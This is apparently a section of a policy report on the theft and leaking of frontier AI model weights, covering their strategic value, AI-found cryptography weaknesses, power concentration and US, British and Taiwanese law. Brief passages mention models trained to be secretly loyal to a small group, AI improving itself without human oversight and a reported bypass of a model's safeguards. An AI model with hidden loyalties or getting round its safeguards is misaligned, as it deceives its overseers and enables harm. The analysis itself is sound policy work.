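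In its essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic similarly argues that China is close behind because of large-scale distillation and gaps in the export rules. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since imitators take its customers. The estimate that distillation closes half the gap is also uncertain, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without it. Chinese developers have made advances of their own, such as DeepSeek's methods for getting more out of fewer chips.

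Still, a state considering a theft would already have much of what it wanted, because distillation gives its companies an approximate copy of a released model after some months. Theft would give it an exact copy at once, possibly before the release. If the distillation estimate is right, stealing a newly released model would gain China six and a half months, the lag that remains despite distillation. If American companies stopped distillation altogether and the lag grew to 13 months, the same theft would gain China twice as much time and, under the formula in the previous section, do roughly four times as much harm.

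The advantage would also run out after about seven months, going by Epoch AI's average. A state could avoid this if its hackers stayed inside the developer's network and took each new model as it appeared. This would be much worse than a single theft, because the state would have the current American model for as long as nobody noticed the hackers.

### When the stolen model does research

The advantage might last if the state used the model to build better ones. In that case, even a small lead can come to matter much more. Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* present this as the most worrying case.

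Suppose a developer's capability, on some scale of research output, doubles every D months. A rival seven months behind is then less capable by a factor of 2^(7/D). If progress is steady, the rival stays seven months behind, but the capability gap is larger when D is short. The table also shows what happens if the rival steals the leader's model, catches up, and then advances at half the leader's pace because it has fewer chips.

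| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage from a seven-month lead | Leader's advantage six months after the theft |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 5.0 times | 2.0 times |

In the bottom row, the theft erases the leader's fivefold advantage. The leader then pulls ahead again and is twice as capable as the thief after six months. But the thief keeps its seven-month gain. Without the theft, it would have started seven months behind and, advancing at the same slow pace, would have been ten months behind after six months instead of three.

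This assumes that AI can do most of the research and that a state with far fewer chips can keep up half the pace. Neither is certain. Even a million automated researchers would have to test their ideas, and the tests would use the same chips that the researchers run on. The weights also don't include the developer's training methods, although a good enough model might help to work those out. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that advanced chips and memory are the constraint that decides how fast China can move, and that talent, electricity and data matter much less.

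In most cases, then, stealing the weights of a model that is a few months ahead would save a rival state a few months. The theft could be worth much more if AI research is speeding up sharply at the time, a possibility that developers now take seriously. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, warned against letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

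### The encryption discoveries of late 2026

Encryption is a good test of whether a lead in AI can matter for intelligence. Before two computers exchange encrypted data, they usually agree on a secret key by sending each other messages that anyone on the line can record. To calculate the key from those messages, an eavesdropper would have to solve a mathematical problem that would take far too long. A large quantum computer, which would use the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations much faster, could solve some of these problems. Nobody has built one large enough, but governments are moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses problems that should be hard for quantum computers too.

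On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards. An unreleased research version of Claude had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack two of those standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Outside experts concluded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that, against the current standards, the attack takes vastly more computation than older attacks that are already far out of reach. The number of steps has at least 302 digits, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

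The result matters to cryptographers because larger keys in the standards would add much less security under the new attack than they had expected. The group thinks researchers will soon improve the attack. But Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and its other three papers strengthened the case for a slower kind of lattice encryption.

Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had told the government of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", according to the joint statement quoted by Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*. The agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It didn't name the companies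 or the algorithms, according to Sabin (2026) in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*. In its guidance, the NSA doesn't claim that anyone has broken an algorithm.

Some reporters took the warning to be about Anthropic's papers, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the two. But on 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was separate from Anthropic's research. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he described it as new, valid and related to algorithms in use. He wouldn't say which algorithms, or whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. An American official had also called it a different discovery, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic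 Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* (Hindustan Times).

AI companies have reported a weakness in some encryption in use today, but the public doesn't know how serious it is. Gupta wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software "capable of breaking some encryption standards", which goes beyond what any official said on the record. Whitehouse didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and thought it would remain a matter for national security agencies. This suggests that a hostile state could do more with it than a criminal could.

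### Why old messages stay exposed

A spy agency can record encrypted messages today and keep them until it can read them. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* calls this "harvest now, decrypt later", and the NSA believes adversaries are already doing it. The recording includes the messages that set up the encryption key. If the spy agency later finds a fast way to solve the mathematical problem that protects the key, it can calculate the key and read the rest.

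A sender whose encrypted messages have been copied by an intelligence agency can switch to better encryption, but this protects only later messages. The agency's copies still use the old encryption, and the sender can't change them, just as a developer can't change a leaked copy of a model. Once someone has read a message, its contents can't be made secret again. Some messages lose their value in days, but others, such as those that name informants or describe the design of a submarine, can do damage for decades.

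The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a rule for judging whether encrypted messages will stay secret long enough. Let x be the number of years a message must stay secret, y the years it will take to replace the encryption, and z the years until an adversary can break it. If x + y is greater than z, some messages will become readable while they still need to be secret. With x = 10, y = 4 and z = 8, a message sent today becomes readable two years too early, and one sent just before the encryption is replaced becomes readable six years too early.

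Stolen weights could make z smaller. A state that had the model could use it to look for the same weakness, and for others that the developer hadn't thought of. The state would need to pay for the computing and know what to ask. It might do better to steal the discovery itself, since a mathematical method may fit on a few pages, which a spy could photograph even if the weights were well guarded.

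The stolen model might mainly save China time. If China would find the same weakness with its own models seven months later, the theft would let it read the messages it has stored seven months sooner. It could also read new messages from anyone who hadn't yet switched to new encryption, which could be very useful during a war or a negotiation. But the NCSC wants the highest-priority British systems to switch by the end of 2030, about four years away, and a seven-month American lead covers only about a seventh of that time. For most stored secrets, replacing old encryption quickly matters more than preventing any one theft.

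Preventing the theft matters more if Chinese models would not find the weakness for years, or if defenders need only a few months to fix it. About 70 percent of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, according to Martin, so some defenders are well ahead of the deadline. If the attack requires a quantum computer, even a state that has stolen the method cannot use it yet.

### The danger of a single holder

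Many arguments for guarding weights assume that everyone is safer if only the United States has the best models, but some people disagree. Theodore Hall, a young physicist who passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, later explained that he had feared an American monopoly on the atomic bomb. One could similarly argue that a power with a much better AI model than any other can threaten everybody else, and that two powers with equal models restrain each other.

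The danger could also come from inside the country that holds the model. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. A coup normally requires the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. Leaders with exclusive access to AI that could replace those people would not need their cooperation. These leaders could also train models to be secretly loyal to them.

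This is a valid concern about who controls a frontier model, but it doesn't justify welcoming a theft. When a state steals weights and keeps them to itself, one more government has the model, and citizens of both countries have no more control over it than before. Anthropic argues that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech and repress dissidents, so a stolen model could strengthen the kind of power that people fear. A public leak would spread the model more widely, but criminals would get it too. Davidson and colleagues recommend measures that don't require a leak, such as giving several institutions access to the strongest models and checking those models for hidden loyalties.

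Good security can still make concentrated power worse if companies also use it to avoid outside scrutiny. Kaplan wants independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. A company could refuse on security grounds, since each evaluator would be another potential insider threat. It would be better to vet the evaluators and let them work on the company's own machines, where they can examine a model without taking a copy.

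### Fear on both sides

Fear of China can also encourage the race that makes theft dangerous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. On that reasoning, people who want slower AI development should also want better security, because a theft would take away the time they hoped to spend on safety.

Qian doubts that any lead would be enough to let the United States slow down. Several people in Washington told Qian that the country should get further ahead so that it could do so, but none could say how far. Qian thinks selective evidence sustains the fear. For example, people point to famous researchers who have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. If Qian is right, better protection of weights would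 by itself do little to calm the race.

Some people who cite the AI race with China don't act as if they believe in it. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that with a lead of six to nine months "every month counts", but 80,000 Hours points out that he also pushed to loosen restrictions on NVIDIA's sales abroad. Someone afraid of China's progress would worry about chips at least as much as about spies, because a state that stole the weights would need chips for nearly everything it might do with them.

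In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in an article on the risks of AI. He called them signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities and warned of serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, Martin reports. He didn't claim that anyone had used either model against China, and he didn't mention China's own hacking.

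Chen runs an intelligence service, so he has reasons to exaggerate, but American officials have the same concern about a stolen model in Chinese hands. If he is sincere, his ministry has a defensive reason to steal the weights, which it could use to find flaws in Chinese power stations before the Americans do. American officials who discovered such a theft could not tell whether the ministry meant to fix Chinese systems or attack American ones, and it could do both with the same weights.

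## Criminal law that already covers taking weights

Congress passed the main federal laws on theft, hacking and spying long before frontier models existed, and none of these laws mentions model weights. To use them, prosecutors would have to treat weights as something the law already protects, such as a trade secret or information about national defence. How well this works depends mostly on who took the weights and why, and much less on how dangerous the model is.

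### What prosecutors have to prove

The two crimes that best fit taking weights are in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. The Act defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. A closed model's weights almost certainly qualify, because the definition covers technical information in any form and a developer that makes two people approve every access can easily show that it tried to protect them.

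Section 1831 of the federal criminal code covers economic espionage. It makes it a crime to take, copy or send a trade secret without permission, or to knowingly receive a stolen one, while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, its agent or an organisation it substantially controls. Section 1832 covers theft of trade secrets and doesn't require a link to a foreign government. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would harm the owner.

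Section 1832 also requires a link to commerce. Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at Goldman Sachs, copied the bank's trading software, but in 2012 a federal appeals court threw out his conviction because the bank used the software only internally and never meant to sell it. Later that year, Congress widened the law to cover products and services that a company uses in commerce, so it probably now protects a model that a developer keeps for its own research.

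Hackers usually face charges under section 1030, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Someone who gets information from a computer without permission commits a felony if they did it for financial gain or to further another crime, or if the information is worth more than $5,000, as any frontier model is. The law also covers people who exceed the access they have, but the Supreme Court read this narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police officer who took money to look up a licence plate in a police database hadn't broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a bad reason. By the same logic, an engineer who is allowed to open the weights file might not be committing computer fraud by copying it for a buyer.

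Section 2511 makes it a crime to record a private conversation without the consent of at least one participant, or to intercept data as it travels between computers. Courts have generally held that copying a stored file is not interception, so the law would apply to someone who stole weights only if they captured them during a transfer.

The last group of laws, sections 793 to 798, contains what remains of the Espionage Act of 1917 and later additions. Section 794 carries the heaviest penalty in the table, but all of these laws apply poorly to privately owned weights.

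| Section | Crime | Longest prison term per count | Highest standard fine for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831 | Economic espionage | 15 years | $5 million |
| 1832 | Theft of trade secrets | 10 years | $250,000 |
| 1030 | Taking valuable information from a computer without permission | 5 years (10 for a repeat offender) | $250,000 |
| 1030 | Taking information that the government protects for defence or foreign relations, and passing it on or keeping it | 10 years (20 for a repeat offender) | $250,000 |
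| 793 | Gathering, disclosing or, through gross negligence, losing national defence information | 10 years | $250,000 |
| 794 | Delivering national defence information to a foreign government | Life, or death in limited cases | $250,000 |
| 795 to 797 | Making or publishing unauthorised images of defence installations | 1 year | $100,000 |
| 798 | Disclosing classified information about codes or communications intelligence | 10 years | $250,000 |
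| 2511 | Unlawful interception | 5 years | $250,000 |

A court can exceed the standard fine and impose up to twice what the offender gained or the victim lost. Companies face larger fines than people do. A company that buys a stolen trade secret can be fined three times what the secret was worth to it, including the research costs it avoided. If that value were the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, the fine could reach $234 million.

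### Why the Espionage Act fits badly

The phrase "relating to the national defense" in section 793 sounds broad enough to cover a model that can break into military networks. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court read the phrase broadly, to include the armed forces and related activities of national preparedness.

But later courts have generally limited the Act to information that the government itself keeps secret. In 1945 an appeals court reversed the espionage conviction of Edmund Heine, who had compiled reports on the American aircraft industry from magazines, books and other public sources and sent them to Germany. The reports were clearly useful to an enemy, but the government had not tried to keep their contents secret.

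Unlike Heine's sources, weights are kept secret, but by the developer rather than the government. Officials can't easily fix this by classifying the weights, because the 2009 executive order on classification lets them classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. Nuclear secrecy law is unusual in covering some information that private people create on their own.

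Prosecutors would have a much better case over a model that a company had trained on classified data for the military, since the government would have a strong claim to control the weights. They might also use section 798 against a spy who stole the encryption discovery that AI companies reported to the National Security Agency, provided the government could lawfully classify it. An Espionage Act charge over the weights of an ordinary commercial model would be untested, and a judge might well reject it because the accused could fairly say that nobody had warned them that a company's product was a defence secret.

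### Linwei Ding and the Google secrets

The trial of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, is the best guide to how trade-secret laws work in an AI case, though he doesn't seem to have taken any weights. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), relaying Reuters, gives a higher figure of about 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets.

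Those secrets described Google's custom AI chips, its other processors, a network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The secrets were closer to algorithmic insights than to weights, because a company with these plans could try to build machines for training models but would still need a model.

At the same time, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one startup in China and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told possible investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said an intern scanned his Google badge to make him seem to be at the office while he was in China promoting the company. In late 2023 he applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai. That December, less than two weeks before he resigned,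 he downloaded the files to his own computer.

On 29 January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Each espionage count carried a maximum of 15 years and each theft count a maximum of 10, for a total of 175 years. The FBI called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

The espionage convictions stood until August. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled before the trial that section 1831 doesn't require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. But prosecutors still had to show that when Ding took the secrets, he knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit.

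The espionage charges against Ding failed over the timing of his intent. He had finished copying by the spring of 2023, but the evidence about the Chinese government came from that autumn and winter. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports Chhabria's finding that by then Ding had perhaps "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Prosecutors also relied on the December download to his computer. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges* reports that Chhabria told them they had never connected his later intentions with the theft. He acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and let the seven theft counts stand.

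The remaining counts still carried up to 70 years in total. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc* reports that prosecutors had asked for 70 months and the defence for three months of home confinement. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the federal sentencing guidelines recommended zero to six months, and Chhabria went above them because he thought they understated the seriousness of the crime. He also ordered Ding to pay restitution, which NDTV Profit puts at more than $189,000 and Soha at more than $198,000.

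For theft, the guidelines base the recommended sentence largely on how much money the victim lost. A range as low as Ding's suggests that the court attributed little loss to Google. Someone who stole weights could face a much longer recommended sentence, because the guidelines let a court measure loss by the cost of developing the stolen information, and a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The thief's lawyers would argue that the developer still has its model and is still selling it. That argument is reasonable after a private theft but weaker after a public leak, when other companies can offer the same model for less.

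Ding is appealing against his conviction. The State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Economic espionage has been hard to prosecute even when the link to a government was plain. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, and the department cannot bring the same charges again, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026).

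### The recorder at OpenAI

Prosecutors have so far used a more modest law against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty and has not stood trial.

On 30 September 2026 an OpenAI team that searches for surveillance equipment found a small audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that Alfozan had planted it about two days earlier, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The FBI later found an identical recorder in a bag he had left at the office, Information Age reports. OpenAI also said he planned to place more recorders in sensitive areas, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused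 of planting bug in office* (2026).

FBI agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day. The company said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴* reports that a grand jury indicted him on 27 October for unlawful interception. The charge carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

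Officials have described the case as a matter of national security, but the charge so far is not a national security offense. Prosecutors alleged in October that a Saudi military official had paid for business-class flights home for Alfozan's wife and son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). That month the FBI was considering whether the evidence supported a charge of economic espionage. In mid-November, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government.

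Prosecutors hardened their position again within days. In a filing of 23 November, they described hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens from meetings or conversations at OpenAI. Many involved what "may be trade secrets", according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Prosecutors also reported finding a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership, and said Alfozan appeared to have uploaded some recordings to Dropbox. His lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government.

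The next day Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. On 25 November prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail, arguing that his Saudi connections gave him a reason to flee. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that they were due to argue for this at a hearing on 3 December. His trial is set to begin on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

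An interception charge appeals to prosecutors because it requires little proof. They need to show that the defendant deliberately recorded private conversations, but not that anyone discussed a trade secret or that a foreign government stood to benefit. But the maximum sentence is five years, even if the recordings reveal the design of OpenAI's next model. To get a longer sentence, prosecutors will probably need to prove what the defendant meant to do with the recordings, and they lacked that kind of evidence against Ding.

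### Four people and the same file

Trade-secret theft is a good fit for an engineer who copies her employer's weights and sells them to a buyer abroad, since the sale is plainly for someone else's economic benefit and she must know that it will hurt her employer. She faces up to ten years in prison on each count. If the buyer is a foreign government or a company controlled by one, prosecutors can also charge economic espionage, which carries a maximum of 15 years.

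Prosecutors would need to prove that she knew who the buyer was. Ding's acquittal also shows why the order of events matters. If she copied the file in March with no buyer in mind and met a foreign official in September, the copying alone might count only as theft. But section 1831 also covers sending a trade secret, so handing the file to the official would be a new crime, this time committed with the necessary knowledge. A completed sale to a government would make a much stronger case than Ding's, because prosecutors never showed that he had given anything to the Chinese government.

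If the buyer were a private foreign company, the espionage charge would probably fail, even if the company later shared the model with its government. Prosecutors might then add a charge under export-control law.

Now suppose the engineer posts the weights online in protest because she thinks no company should control such a model. Trade-secret theft fits this less well than it fits the sale, because Section 1832 requires intent to use the secret for somebody's economic benefit. Prosecutors could argue that she wanted other companies to have the model for free. She could reply that she expected some people to profit from it but didn't act for that reason, and a jury might believe her.

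Economic espionage might fit the leaker better. Under section 1831, the benefit to a foreign government doesn't have to be economic, and knowing about it is enough. Anyone who posts a frontier model on the open internet can guess that foreign intelligence services will download it. No prosecutor seems to have tried this argument against someone who released a secret to the public. A court might resist it, because it would turn almost any serious public leak into espionage.

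The computer-fraud charge against her would depend on how her employer had organised access. If she could open the weights as part of her job, she could rely on *Van Buren* in her defence. If she tricked a colleague into giving the second approval, she reached a file she had no right to open, and the charge would be much stronger. Trade-secret law protects whistleblowers who report a suspected crime in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but not someone who gave the whole model to the public.

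Prosecutors might also try copyright law, which has criminal penalties for some wilful copying. Meta relied on copyright when it asked websites to remove LLaMA. But whether copyright can protect weights is unsettled, because a training program, rather than a person, produces them.

An outsider who breaks in and copies the weights is the easiest of the four to charge. He had no permission to use the computers, and the file is worth far more than $5,000, so section 1030 applies even if he did it out of curiosity. If he meant to sell the weights, prosecutors can add trade-secret theft. If he got in by deceiving people, they might add wire fraud, since the Supreme Court decided in 1987 that a business's confidential information can count as its property. Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison. A hacker who works for a foreign intelligence service also falls under section 1831, because his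 job is to benefit a foreign government.

When a foreign government's hacker steals weights, the hard part is arresting him. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies and with economic espionage. None of them appears to have stood trial.

The last person is a stranger who finds the posted file and downloads it. He never accesses the developer's computers, so the computer-fraud law doesn't seem to apply. Knowingly receiving a stolen trade secret is a crime, but only while it is still a secret and only if the recipient has the intent that section 1831 or 1832 requires. Once thousands of people have the weights, competitors can easily get them too, and it becomes very hard to argue that the weights are valuable because they are secret.

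The law doesn't set a number of downloads after which information stops being secret. In a 2004 civil case about a program that unlocked DVDs, a California appeals court refused to uphold an order against one of the people who had posted it, because the program was already all over the internet and the information was probably no longer secret. A company that takes leaked weights in the first hour to use in its own product is therefore at greater legal risk than a hobbyist who downloads them a month later.

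The engineer who posted the file can still be prosecuted after the weights become public, because they were secret when she copied them. But once they are public, few charges are available against the people who keep circulating the model. Prosecutors can charge someone who uses it to defraud or hack a victim, as they could if he had used any other tool. Most people who only download and keep the file would probably face no federal charge.

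### Britain and Taiwan

Britain, where the frontier developer Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has newer laws. Under section 2 of the National Security Act 2023, obtaining or disclosing a trade secret without authorisation carries up to 14 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the person knew, or ought reasonably to have known, that they had no authorisation. They must also prove that the person either intended to benefit a foreign power or acted on behalf of one and knew, or should have known, that they were doing so.

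Section 1 of the same Act carries a life sentence, and prosecutors might be able to use it where they would struggle to use the American Espionage Act. It covers "protected information", meaning information to which access is restricted, or could reasonably be expected to be restricted, to protect the safety or interests of the United Kingdom. The government doesn't have to own or classify the information, so prosecutors could argue that the definition covers the weights of a model with unusual hacking ability, even though a company made them for profit. Here too they would have to prove a link with a foreign power. They would also have to prove that the person acted for a purpose they knew, or should have known, was harmful to the country.

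The Act is therefore well suited to prosecuting an engineer recruited by a foreign spy agency, but not one who posts the weights for everyone as a protest. The protester would not be acting for a foreign power, and knowing that one might download the file isn't the same as intending to benefit it. Ding might also have had a good defence, since British prosecutors would have needed evidence that he acted for the Chinese government or meant to help it.

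Taiwan's National Security Act comes closer to covering what Ding did. A 2022 amendment protects trade secrets in a list of "national core key technologies", which includes advanced chipmaking. Taking such a secret for a foreign country, for China or for an organisation that either controls carries five to 12 years in prison. Taking one to use it outside Taiwan carries three to ten years, and prosecutors don't have to show that any government would benefit. If the technology Ding took had been on the list, his plan to rebuild Google's platform in China would have been enough to meet this second offence's requirement of intended use abroad. He would then have faced at least three years, whereas the American trade-secret laws set no minimum.

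Taiwanese prosecutors used the law in August 2025 against three engineers who had worked for TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. One had moved to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies TSMC with equipment. The prosecutors said he got former colleagues to give him confidential details of TSMC's newest manufacturing process so that Tokyo Electron could win more of TSMC's business. The prosecutors asked for prison terms of 14, nine and seven years. Japan is friendly to Taiwan, and the alleged motive was commercial, so American prosecutors would have had trouble bringing an economic espionage charge on the same facts.

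Taiwan's approach depends on officials keeping the list up to date. They can easily list a chipmaking process because it changes only every few years, but a model can go from the frontier to second-rate within months. A list of particular models would soon cover the wrong ones. A list covering all weights above some level of capability would last longer, though officials would have to decide how to measure capability.

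## Proposed crimes and prison terms for releasing or exporting weights

Federal law deals fairly well with someone who steals weights to sell them, but poorly with someone who releases them to the public. Since 2024, politicians and their advisers have proposed several new crimes involving AI models, most with a maximum sentence of 20 years, twice the maximum for trade-secret theft. Few of these proposals were written to address leaks. The rest were meant to stop companies from publishing their own weights, cut trade with China, prevent imitation, or halt the development of the most powerful AI. Whether a leaker would be guilty often depends on exactly how a proposal defines its terms.

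### A ban on publishing powerful models

In March 2024 Gladstone AI, a small American company, published a report that the State Department had commissioned for $250,000. Gladstone recommended that the government urgently consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with jail as a possible penalty. It also wanted Congress to forbid companies to train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Congress would have had to decide the length of sentences and whether prosecutors must prove intent to do harm. The report did not represent the government's views, and Congress has not enacted the ban.

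Gladstone was mainly concerned with companies that choose to publish their weights, but a law against publication could also cover an employee who posted her company's weights in protest. Prosecutors wouldn't have to show that she meant somebody to profit, which trade-secret law requires. They would need another law to charge a spy who took the weights home in secret, because he would not have published them.

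### A ban on AI trade with China

In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, who had questioned Meta about the LLaMA leak, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. It would forbid anyone to export AI technology or intellectual property to China, or import either from there. The definition covers anything that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities and includes trade secrets, so closed weights clearly fall within it. Anyone who wilfully broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, the criminal penalties for export violations in the U.S. Code.

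In export cases, "wilfully" generally means the person knew the export was illegal. This is often easier to prove than economic espionage, because prosecutors don't have to show that the Chinese government would benefit. An engineer who secretly sold weights to a private company in Shanghai would be easy to prosecute under Hawley's bill.

It is less clear whether the ban covers a public leak. Exporting normally means sending something out of the country, and someone who posts a file on an American website hasn't obviously done that, though she knows that people in China will download it. But the ban has no exception for published information, so a court might apply it to her, and also to an American company that openly published its own model.

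The import ban could affect many more people, because it seems to cover anyone in the United States who downloads a Chinese open-weight model such as GLM-5.3. An American who knew about the ban could in theory go to prison for 20 years for downloading a file that is freely available elsewhere.

Hawley's bill would also forbid Americans from intentionally working on AI with Chinese universities, companies or government bodies, or sending them information about AI research. Individuals could be fined up to $1 million and companies up to $100 million, and both would lose their federal contracts and licences. An American professor who emailed a draft AI paper to a co-author at a university in Beijing might break this rule even if the research didn't involve a frontier model.

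The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) lists Hawley as its only sponsor, and in July 2026 the bill was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### The export rule that covered closed weights

The Commerce Department keeps a list of goods, software and technology that need a licence for export to certain countries. It added AI weights to the list for the first time in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Federal Register summary of the rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, describes a new control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Dual-use models have both civilian and military uses.

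The control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade-law firm, explains that the control exempted all open-weight models and any closed models weaker than the best open ones. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could also send their own weights abroad without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo, such as China.

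Exempting the weaker closed models made sense, since leaking one would add little to what people could already download. The threshold itself was a cruder test of danger. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token the model reads. A closed model with 52 billion active parameters, as many as Mistral Large 4 has, would therefore reach the threshold only after

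10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 52 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁴ tokens,

or about 320 trillion. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 15 trillion. An efficient new model could thus stay below the threshold even if it was far more capable than the models of 2025.

The rule relied on the same 20-year penalty for wilful violations. An employee who put the file on an open server by mistake would not have committed a crime, but the Commerce Department can impose civil penalties without proving that anyone meant to break the law. The statute sets these at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, before adjusting for inflation.

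Someone who leaked a covered model to the public would probably have broken the rule when people abroad began to download it. Someone else who shared the weights a month later could have argued that they were by then widely available and therefore exempt.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and planned to repeal it. The announcement left the rule legally in effect, as the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, pointed out a year later in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury therefore advised companies that exported weights to keep checking whether the rule covered them, partly because the government has five years to pursue a violation.

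The department formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026 and removed the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The new rule concentrates on chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed.

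This could make it harder for a Chinese company to run stolen weights on rented servers abroad, but the limit is high. An NVIDIA H200 counts for about 15,800 points, so a data centre could rent out roughly 760 of them, or 95 eight-processor servers, without exceeding it. Those servers could produce about 32 billion tokens a day, by the optimistic estimate used earlier for a model like Mistral Large 4.

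Export law could still apply to some leaks, because even items that aren't on the control list need a licence if they are going to an embargoed country, to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, or to a company on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist. The department added Zhipu in January 2025. An engineer who knowingly sold Zhipu the weights of an American model could face up to 20 years in prison if a court agreed that export law covers weights. Selling them to an unlisted company in Japan would probably break no export rule.

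### The June 2026 letters to Anthropic

The Commerce Department can also tell a single company that it needs a licence. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring one before any foreigner anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that another American company had told senior officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities.

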